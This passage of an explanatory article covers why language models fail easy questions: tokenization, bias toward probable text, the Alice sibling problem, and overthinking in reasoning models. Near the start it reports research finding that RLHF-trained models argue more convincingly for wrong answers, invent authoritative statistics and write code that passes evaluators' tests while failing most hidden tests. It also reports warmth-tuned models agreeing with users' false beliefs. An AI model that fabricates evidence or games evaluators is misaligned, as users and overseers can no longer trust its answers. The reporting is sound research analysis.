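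Comments from the evaluators suggest why. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as a set of statistics, looked authoritative. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. On one problem, the tuned model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but typically failed the evaluators' first test.

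To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the figures in the table only from questions that both models got wrong. The table shows that wrong answers became harder to catch, but it doesn't measure whether they became more common. In a further experiment, the team trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which supports the explanation. All of the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

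Research on a different kind of training suggests that making a model more agreeable can lead it to give more wrong answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The training data, described in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, consisted of 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, in which each model response was rewritten in a friendlier tone but with the same content.

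The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). The average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

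Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Three of the models, fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. And on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models mostly matched the originals, so the training had not damaged their abilities across the board. (The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.)

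The study used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, so the models learned to imitate warm responses and were not rewarded for human approval. It therefore shows how a warm manner can affect accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show that human feedback is to blame. If people prefer warmer responses when they compare them, RLHF would push models in the same direction, though perhaps not as far, because raters can also mark down mistakes they notice.

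### Which questions would suffer?

An incentive to guess matters only on questions where a model would otherwise abstain, and most of those are hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is more than 75% confident on 95 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones. Under the three-point penalty, it should answer only those 125. Without a penalty, it should answer all 200, which adds 5 guesses on the easy questions and 70 on the hard ones. The incentive should therefore add wrong answers at every level of difficulty, but especially on hard questions. This fits the Nature study's finding that errors rose with difficulty while avoidance mostly did not.

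Overconfidence also affects answers at every difficulty level, because it changes only how sure they look. It makes the remaining errors on easy questions harder to spot but not more common.

The Nature study found larger gains on hard questions than on easy ones between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Training for approval ought to produce the opposite pattern, because raters who know the answer will mark down a wrong one. Rewards should therefore be more accurate on easy questions, where raters can more often check the answer.

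An important exception is when the user has already suggested a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to their questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models then made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, describes an experiment in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. These questions are easy, and the models may well be able to answer them correctly, but they get them wrong by agreeing with the user. The Nature study's prompts contained no such suggestions, so agreement with users can't explain its results.

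Of these explanations, only the alignment tax predicts that a model will stop giving right answers to easy questions that it used to get right when simply asked. The evidence for it doesn't show how much of the loss was on easy questions. None of these explanations accounts for a model miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because any rater would notice that mistake, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still gives more credit for a correct count than for a wrong one.

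## Why does a model that solves hard problems slip on simple ones?

People find it absurd to miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because they can look at the letters one at a time. A language model, whatever its size, does not receive individual letters. Other simple tasks also depend on things people do without effort, such as following a procedure the same way whether or not the answer sounds natural.

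### Letters and digits inside tokens

Developers set a model's vocabulary of tokens before training it, usually with byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Common words usually become one token and rarer words several. GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry".

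The model represents each token with its own learned set of numbers. The token for "berry" doesn't show that the word contains two Rs, so the model has to learn this from text that happens to reveal it.

Numbers have the same problem. GPT-3's vocabulary may include a token for 710 but none for 711. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut every long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, while the first two generations of LLaMA get one token per digit. Cutting from the left is awkward for addition, which works from the right. Commas force the groups to line up, as in this example from Singh and Strouse:

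| | Tokens without commas | Digit groups with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

On the right, the last group of the sum depends only on the last group of each number. On the left, the "36" depends on the final 0 and 6 and also on the last digits of "208" and "945".

Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well in the same places, so the gain probably didn't come simply from the models' familiarity with commas in long numbers. Separators that kept the left-to-right grouping of digits didn't help.

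The errors also followed a pattern that people's addition mistakes don't. In a larger set of problems without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8% right when the sum had more digits than either number. In almost all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, immediately after the first token, was wrong.

Accuracy hardly depended on the number of carries. It fell with carries in the Nature study, but the drop may reflect length, since longer numbers tend to produce more carries. Splitting numbers into groups of three can't explain any of the LLaMA models' addition errors, because those models receive every digit separately.

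Larger models were better at overcoming bad digit grouping, though GPT-4 still benefited from commas. Written steps helped more. When the solved examples repeated the problem with commas before giving the answer, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the question itself had commas. The model could already add the numbers, but it needed an extra step to put them in a usable form.

### Is it the tokens or the counting?

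Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, ran a similar experiment on letters. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of As and Bs and asked how many As there were. The strings were either plain, so the tokenizer merged neighboring letters, or separated by quotation marks and commas, so each letter had its own token. The model either answered directly or counted step by step. Each figure comes from 1,000 strings.

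| Accuracy at counting As | Plain, direct | Separated, direct | Plain, step by step | Separated, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1% | 50.7% | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1% | 15.8% | 9.1% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% |

On strings of more than 20 letters, separating the letters barely helped a model that answered directly, and counting step by step made the model less accurate when the letters weren't separated. Doing both made it much more accurate.

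Models probably slip on simple problems because they pass text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations they can perform in sequence before producing the next token. Counting letters one at a time takes more operations as the string gets longer. If the model writes down a running total, it can read the total back and continue, so the number of layers no longer limits the count. But the running total helps only if the model adds the right number at each step, and a token that merges three letters can obscure that number.

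This would explain why a larger study reached a different conclusion. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on counting every letter in each of 10,000 words. Even the best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the models did so in more than half. The models rarely listed a letter that wasn't in the word. They mostly went wrong on repeated letters, usually by counting too few. A word's frequency in ordinary text made almost no difference.

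Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization is not the main problem. Their best evidence is that models miscounted letters occurring exactly twice in a word about equally often whether both copies were in one token or in two. But the model has no direct access to individual letters in either case, so the comparison shows only that the position of the token boundary matters little. Fu and colleagues also told the models to output the counts immediately, and Zhang and colleagues found that separating the letters helped much less with direct answers. Counting seems to be the main obstacle when a model answers directly, while the lack of access to individual letters seems to be the main obstacle when it counts in steps.

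Another way to test this is to build models that read bytes, which for English text are single characters. Researchers often compare them with ordinary models on CUTE, a set of small spelling and editing tasks. In one item, reproduced in *StochasTok* (2025), the model must add a "b" after every "e" in "there", which gives "thebreb".

In *Byte Language Models* (2026), five ordinary models spelled out between 52% and 82% of the words in CUTE correctly, while the matching byte models spelled nearly all of them. The ordinary models did better on random strings of letters, which they spelled correctly at least 99% of the time. A tokenizer has no long tokens for nonsense, so it presumably breaks a random string into very short pieces.

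Access to individual letters doesn't always mean a model can rearrange them. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model was better at spelling than an ordinary model with 7.5 billion parameters, but both correctly swapped two letters in a word only about 2% of the time.

Further training can also provide much of the missing knowledge without changing the tokens. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting an existing model, Olmo 3, from tokens to bytes. The original scored 56.9 on CUTE and the converted model 78.6. But Olmo 3 scored 72.9 when it kept its ordinary tokens and received the same further training, so most of the gain came from the training, which included a small share of exercises modelled on the test. Reasoning can also help without changing the tokens. For a 27-billion-parameter model in *One Byte, One Token* (2026), bytes raised the score from 75.2% to 84.0% when the model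 answered directly, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% when it reasoned first.

None of these experiments used anagrams, on which the Nature study found some of the clearest failures. Anagrams should cause the same problem, because shuffling a word's letters changes how the tokenizer splits it. The model then has to find a word with the same letters, even though that word may share no tokens with the shuffled version.

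McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, gave five large models a spelling test and found that they had reliably learned how their tokens are spelled. The researchers needed to check this because they were looking for a different weakness, using tasks that involve rearranging letters and words.

### Probable answers displace correct ones

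McCoy and colleagues expected pretraining to make models favor probable text even on tasks with one right answer, where it shouldn't matter how natural the answer sounds. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including counting words, sorting lists, multiplying and decoding simple ciphers.

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and shifting every letter back by 13 recovers the message. The researchers made messages whose decoded text varied in probability. The likely ones were sentences from a news service. For the unlikely ones, they replaced some words and shuffled most of the rest, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones.

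Bayes' rule explains why this could happen. The probability of an answer, given the question, depends on two factors:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is as text. A model that applied the cipher perfectly would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. But if the model gives wrong answers even a slight fit, the product of the two factors can be higher for a common wrong answer than for a less common correct one.

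In one test, the right answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, using invented figures, that the coded letters alone made "chanted" 4 times as likely as "changed", but the rest of the sentence made "changed" 20 times as likely as "chanted". Taken together, "changed" would be 5 times as likely. The two words also differ by only one letter, and with a shift of 13 the code for "t" is "g", which may have made the mistake easier. When the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with a less likely one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the correct answer.

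The effect was larger on some other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was unlikely. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy ranged from 83% to 2% depending on how likely the result was. The probability of the input mattered much less, making little or no difference on most tasks. This supports the explanation, since the model has to produce the answer but only has to read the question.

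Models also do better on more common tasks. People post puzzle hints online with a shift of 13, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% for every other shift. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, a task McCoy and colleagues estimate is about 150 times rarer in internet text. Models often counted lists most accurately when the number of words was a multiple of ten, because people write "30" more often than "29".

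Ciphers aren't easy for most people, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models would make mistakes. The study is therefore better evidence that people and models find different things hard than that models fail easy questions. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, and counts to 29 the same way as to any other number. The researchers suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than models are, but they didn't test people under the same conditions.

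GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same sensitivity. Asking GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step raised its accuracy but didn't remove this sensitivity. All the models had been fine-tuned as assistants, so fine-tuning doesn't eliminate it, but we can't tell whether fine-tuning reduces the sensitivity without testing the base models. McCoy and colleagues observed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs did much better. This makes sense because a program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not they form a likely sentence.

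In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the team tested o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages but 47% of the least likely. That 47% was far better than GPT-4's 13%, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages was at least as wide as GPT-4's. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability, o1-preview also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

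o1-preview improved much more on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But the scores may have been so close only because both tasks were now easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words beginning with "i", o1-preview again did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

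### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Sometimes a question contains no rare words and asks for no unusual procedure, but small changes still make a model fail. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, call this the Alice in Wonderland problem. They tested it in four main versions:

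| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A person who understands one version can solve the others by adding one to the number of sisters. But in 60 trials of each version, the June 2023 GPT-4 was right nearly every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Averaged over all four versions, which evens out such extremes, GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%, while most other models scored below 40% and many were close to zero. When models were wrong, they usually answered with the number of sisters stated in the question, which leaves out Alice.

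To check that the models had the necessary skills, the researchers also asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem. Models that failed the original did well on all of these, without the large swings. This makes tokenization an unlikely cause, since the questions contain the same kinds of words and numbers. The models could also do the addition and count Alice as a girl, but often didn't when the question was about her brother.

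The models are probably applying a method from similar questions. In many simple word problems, the number asked for is already in the text or is the sum of two numbers that are. Picking out a number or adding two gives the right answer to two of the three related questions but not to the original. In the inverse-scaling task Memo Trap, a single memorized proverb had a comparable effect. The evidence is less direct for the Alice problem, because nobody has traced the errors to particular training examples. This explanation also doesn't account for why version 4 was so much easier for GPT-4 than version 3. The versions differ in more than their numbers, since versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, which may have contributed.

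Nezhurina and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it still failed a closely related problem. In that problem, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is again seven, Bob's six brothers plus Bob.) The model had learned to solve one form of the problem without learning how to count people in general.

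Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the researchers published the original problem, showed the same pattern in solving the original but doing badly on the Alice-and-Bob problem. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original was in the training data. The fine-tuning experiment shows that this could produce such results, but not that it did.

The problem is easy in the sense that people expect to solve it. It is also a little like a trick question, and some people may forget to count Alice when they answer quickly. But they would probably forget her whatever the numbers were, so the swings in accuracy between versions are better evidence of an unusual weakness than the low averages are.

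Such comparisons need enough trials, because scores vary by chance. A model that correctly answers 90% of questions of a certain kind will often score anywhere from 84% to 96% on a set of 100. If researchers make many altered sets and report the highest and lowest scores, the range will be wide even if the alterations make no difference. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school maths problems from GSM8K into templates and generated altered versions. A modest spread or drop in scores on such versions is therefore weak evidence that a model merely memorized the originals. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that the study provides no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models, and that even GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B handled its problems well.

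Chance can't explain swings between nearly 0% and nearly 100% on the Alice problem, because with 60 attempts the standard error is at most about 6.5 points. But the Alice results come from a handful of similar templates, a limitation Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, while *GSM-Symbolic* covers a wider range of questions. The Alice results are therefore evidence that a model can have this weakness, but they don't measure how many ordinary questions it affects.

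Larger models did better on average. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the smallest models failed nearly every version, so their success rates barely varied between versions. The larger ones solved some versions much more often than others, so this variation grew with size at first.

Reasoning models improved further. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, but both still had large swings. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% over three sets of problems, with only small swings on most of them. On a longer problem about circles of colleagues, though, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its written reasoning) solved 73% of the problems from a 2024 high-school maths competition but only 0.3% of the questions about Alice's friends. The paper came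 out in January 2026, but o3-mini, the newest of these models, dates from January 2025, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

### Why accuracy on easy questions can stall

A simple calculation shows how weaknesses like these could produce the lag in the Nature study. Let $s$ be the chance that a model has the knowledge and skill a question requires, and $w$ the chance that something unrelated to the question's human difficulty spoils the answer, such as badly split digits or a tempting familiar phrase. If the two are independent,

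$$\text{accuracy} = s(1 - w)$$

Suppose that $w$ is 30% for short anagrams and 5% for graduate-level science questions, and that a new model has more skill but the same weaknesses.

| Invented figures | Skill, old model | Skill, new model | Accuracy, old model | Accuracy, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short anagrams | 95% | 99% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 20% | 70% | 19.0% | 66.5% |

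Accuracy on the anagrams can't exceed 70% however much skill the model gains, and it was already close to that limit. Accuracy on the science questions more than triples because lack of skill was the main obstacle there. The anagrams improve less even though the old model was more than 30 points short of a perfect score on them.

The same calculation explains why failures become harder to predict. As a model gets better at hard questions, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from $w$, which depends on details that people don't notice or don't think of as difficult. That would lower difficulty concordance, as Zhou and colleagues found.

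Accuracy stays flat, though, only if the weakness remains about as strong from one model to the next. The Nature study found no clear gain on easy questions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a persistent weakness is plausible there because the two models share a tokenizer. But Singh and Strouse found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on sums without commas. If $w$ for the anagrams fell from 30% to 15% in the new model, its accuracy would rise to 84% and most of the stall would disappear.

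A constant weakness also can't make accuracy fall. Accuracy falls only if $w$ grows faster than skill, as may have happened on the inverse-scaling tasks where larger models had learned a proverb better. The explanation doesn't cover everything in the Nature study either. Splitting words into tokens has little to do with elementary science, where the LLaMA models had some of their clearest failures on easy questions. Those models may have lacked the knowledge.

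## Does training models to reason remove the problem?

A model that answers immediately has to count letters, carry digits and resist familiar phrases without writing anything down. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of steps, which it learns to do largely through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This training rewards correct answers, whereas RLHF rewards responses that people are predicted to prefer. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests. The model tries each problem several times, earning one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and the algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable.

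A persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets no reward under this rule, so this training doesn't encourage the convincing errors that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF. It also reinforces any habit that makes right answers more likely, since the program usually grades only the result. OpenAI (2025) reports in its o3 and o4-mini system card that its reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

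However, the rule gives a right answer the same point whether it takes 40 tokens or 900. "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so the incentive to guess remains. The model also learns very little from a problem it always solves, because no attempt scores better than another. An easy question that the model sometimes gets wrong would be useful for training, but only if its answer can be checked and someone has included it in the training set.

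### Steps can repair a slip or cause one

Writing out steps should help with tasks that tokenization makes hard, such as counting letters and adding long numbers. But each step can also introduce a mistake. If each token is right with probability $p$ and the model can never correct an error, a chain of $T$ tokens is entirely right with probability $p^T$. At 99.99% per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being entirely right. Lawsen (2025) presents this calculation in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* to criticize it, because real models can detect errors and change their approach.

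What matters, then, is how well a model checks itself. Suppose it has an answer that is right with probability $A$, and it checks once more. The check turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability $a$, and a wrong one into a right one with probability $b$. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-a) + (1-A)b$$

The check raises accuracy only if $b/a$ is greater than $A/(1-A)$. For a hard question with $A = 50\%$, the rate at which it fixes wrong answers only has to exceed the rate at which it spoils right ones. For an easy question with $A = 98\%$, the first rate has to be more than 49 times the second. With invented values of 1% for $a$ and 30% for $b$, one more check raises accuracy on the hard question from 50% to 64.5% and lowers it on the easy one from 98% to 97.6%.

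Reasoning can correct a model's errors, but it can also introduce new ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models often gain by recovering from errors in their own working. In responses with no detected error, reasoning and ordinary models both reached 96–99% accuracy, so there was little left to gain. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes models that start with the correct answer but switch to a wrong one while checking it.

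### Small gains on easy questions, large gains on hard ones

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, compared two ordinary models with two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on elementary-school word problems (ASDiv) and high-school competition problems (MATH500).

| | ASDiv, accuracy | ASDiv, tokens | MATH500, accuracy | MATH500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
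| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 166 | 75.4% | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 213 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

This is a lag, and not only because the easy set leaves less room. DeepSeek-R1 makes about 85% fewer errors than Llama on the competition problems but only about a third fewer on the elementary ones. It does almost equally well on both sets, so knowing that a problem comes from elementary school is hardly any help in predicting whether R1 will get it right. (Some of the last 3% may be mistakes in the answer key.)

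The table compares four different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without reasoning, which is possible because many recent models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off. In one such comparison, the 27-billion-parameter model did much better on CUTE's spelling and editing tasks when it reasoned first.

Other matched comparisons show much less benefit from reasoning. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which covers other character-level tasks, Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on and off on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning on when the prompt contained one solved example, and it lost accuracy on a palindrome test. The researchers suspect that written reasoning makes the answer's format vary more. If so, the grader may have rejected some answers that a person would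 accept.

Reasoning also brought no clear gain on other easy tasks. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning at judging the sentiment of a text. Reasoning lowered the score in 36–57% of cases on the simpler tasks and 14% on complex emotion recognition. If reasoning made no difference, we'd expect it to lower the score about half the time, so the results on simpler tasks are better evidence that it doesn't help than that it hurts. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), more reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler tests of working out what other people believe.

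All this makes sense if reasoning helps mainly with questions that take several operations. According to the research summary in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), extra reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, algorithms and formal logic but does little for simple facts. A model that never learned a fact can't work it out by writing more. Models also have little room to improve on easy questions. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% and Qwen3-8B 95.9% on the simple queries in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), compared with 32.1% and 14.0% on the benchmark's harder problems.

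### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

When Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3, it reached 5 within 39 tokens. It then generated another 862 tokens, solving the problem 13 times in all, including once in binary and once in Roman numerals. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

Researchers call this overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as spending tokens on simple questions for little or no gain. Overthinking in this sense wastes tokens but doesn't make the answer wrong.

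Chen and colleagues found the same pattern across the maths sets. Among responses that reached a correct answer at some point, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. The models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. Solutions to hard problems were longer, so total tokens still rose with difficulty. The team then trained QwQ to give shorter responses, which cut its tokens on MATH500 by 48.6% without lowering accuracy, so most of the removed text can't have contributed much to getting the answers right.

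The reward explains this, since it depends only on the final answer and doesn't penalize repetition. The waste continued after the first reasoning models. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, from October 2025, extends the measurements well beyond mathematics, and *Post-Reasoning*, from May 2026, still lists choosing the right amount of reasoning as an open research problem. Users wait longer and pay more, but this becomes a reliability problem only if the extra tokens also change right answers into wrong ones.

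### An apple, an orange and a lot of distraction

Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect. The simplest prompt starts with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and a question about how many fruits you have. A second version uses snippets of Python code in place of the probabilities, and the answer is always 2 in both.

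"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" tested nine reasoning models and varied the length of their reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt asked for more or less reasoning, using a token budget and phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". OpenAI's models used their low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural setup, the prompt left the length open. The study collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy by rank.

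Claude Opus 4 got nearly all the questions with probability statements right when it reasoned little or not at all, and 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With Python snippets, it fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. In the natural setup, with five probability statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with Python snippets it improved when asked to reason more, though from a lower starting point.

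In the natural setup, a model that makes a mistake early will often write more, so a long response may be a result of the mistake. Shortening the response wouldn't then have corrected the answer. That could be what happened to R1, whose accuracy fell only in the natural setup. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups, and because the researchers chose the reasoning budget in the controlled one, the extra reasoning itself probably lowered that model's accuracy.

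In their written reasoning, the models started on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Familiar wording also misled them. One question mentions the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models started solving the famous birthday paradox instead. Adding more distractors improved o3's performance, probably because they disguised the paradox.

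This is a real loss of accuracy on questions that anyone can answer. It is also a loss on questions built to cause it. On ordinary arithmetic sets, including ASDiv and GSM8K, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer, and the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which had defeated larger models, showed little decline either. Their other tasks, predicting students' grades from lifestyle data and solving logic-grid puzzles, gave mixed results that varied by model and setup, and neither is easy in the sense that matters here. (In *The Hot Mess of AI*, longer reasoning also went with less consistent errors.)

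Later work suggests that the effect depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) revisits the question with newer models than earlier studies used, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3. Some models benefit from long reasoning on hard problems, while others do best with short reasoning at any difficulty. The difference seems to come from how developers trained the models after pretraining.

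Distracting details still lowered models' accuracy in 2026. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in each question. Models that reason by default scored 66.5%, against 44.3% for those with no reasoning mode, but the red herring lowered every group's accuracy by 11 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning gives no protection. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because the margin of error could hide a difference of several points and the exam questions are hard even without the red herring.

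Letting a model choose how long to reason doesn't solve the problem by itself. On the logic puzzles, performance declined more clearly in the natural setup, where models made that choice, than under fixed budgets. Models trained to match their effort to the question may do better, but the later studies used other tasks, so they don't show whether such models would still make mistakes when counting fruit.

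### Do ordinary models win on the easiest puzzles?

The best-known claim that reasoning can be a disadvantage on easy problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks take 7 and eight take 255.

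The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones.

According to the abstract, ordinary models outperform reasoning models on small puzzles, but the results section describes their performance as "comparable to, or even better than" that of reasoning models. The weaker wording is safer because each model made only 25 attempts at each puzzle size. With so few attempts, a model with a true success rate of 90% would typically score about 6 percentage points too high or too low, so a modest gap between two models could easily be chance.

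One of the comparisons also favors short answers by design. It gives both models the same total number of tokens and counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose an ordinary model solves a puzzle 60% of the time in 500 tokens, and a reasoning model solves it 95% of the time in 5,000. With 5,000 tokens, the ordinary model gets ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.4^{10}$, or 99.99%. The ordinary model scores higher, even though a user who asked once would be much better off with the reasoning model. The comparison measures efficiency only for users who can tell which attempt is right.

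Shojaee and colleagues also examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. The extra exploration is again mostly wasted effort, but it leads to a wrong answer if the model submits one of those later solutions.

The public dispute about the paper was almost entirely about the collapse on large puzzles. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing of his reply, made three main objections:

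- Long solutions come up against limits on output length, and some models explicitly stop short to avoid writing too much.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, the versions with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat have no solution, so a model could only fail them.
- Asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models did very well. (He ran too few trials to give a firm figure.)

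The second objection was clearly right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes the unsolvable puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from their revised paper. They maintained their position on length. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, and with eight, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the full list would take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen grants that the failures start well below the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway, but that can't explain an illegal move early in the list. His third objection shows that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out by hand without a mistake.

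None of these objections applies to the small puzzles, which are solvable and have short solutions. The small number of attempts and the age of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, are better reasons for caution. The 2026 comparisons on spelling, sentiment and beliefs mostly fit the weaker claim that reasoning adds little on the simplest tasks, and give only scattered support to the claim that it makes performance worse.

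### Answering when the question has no answer

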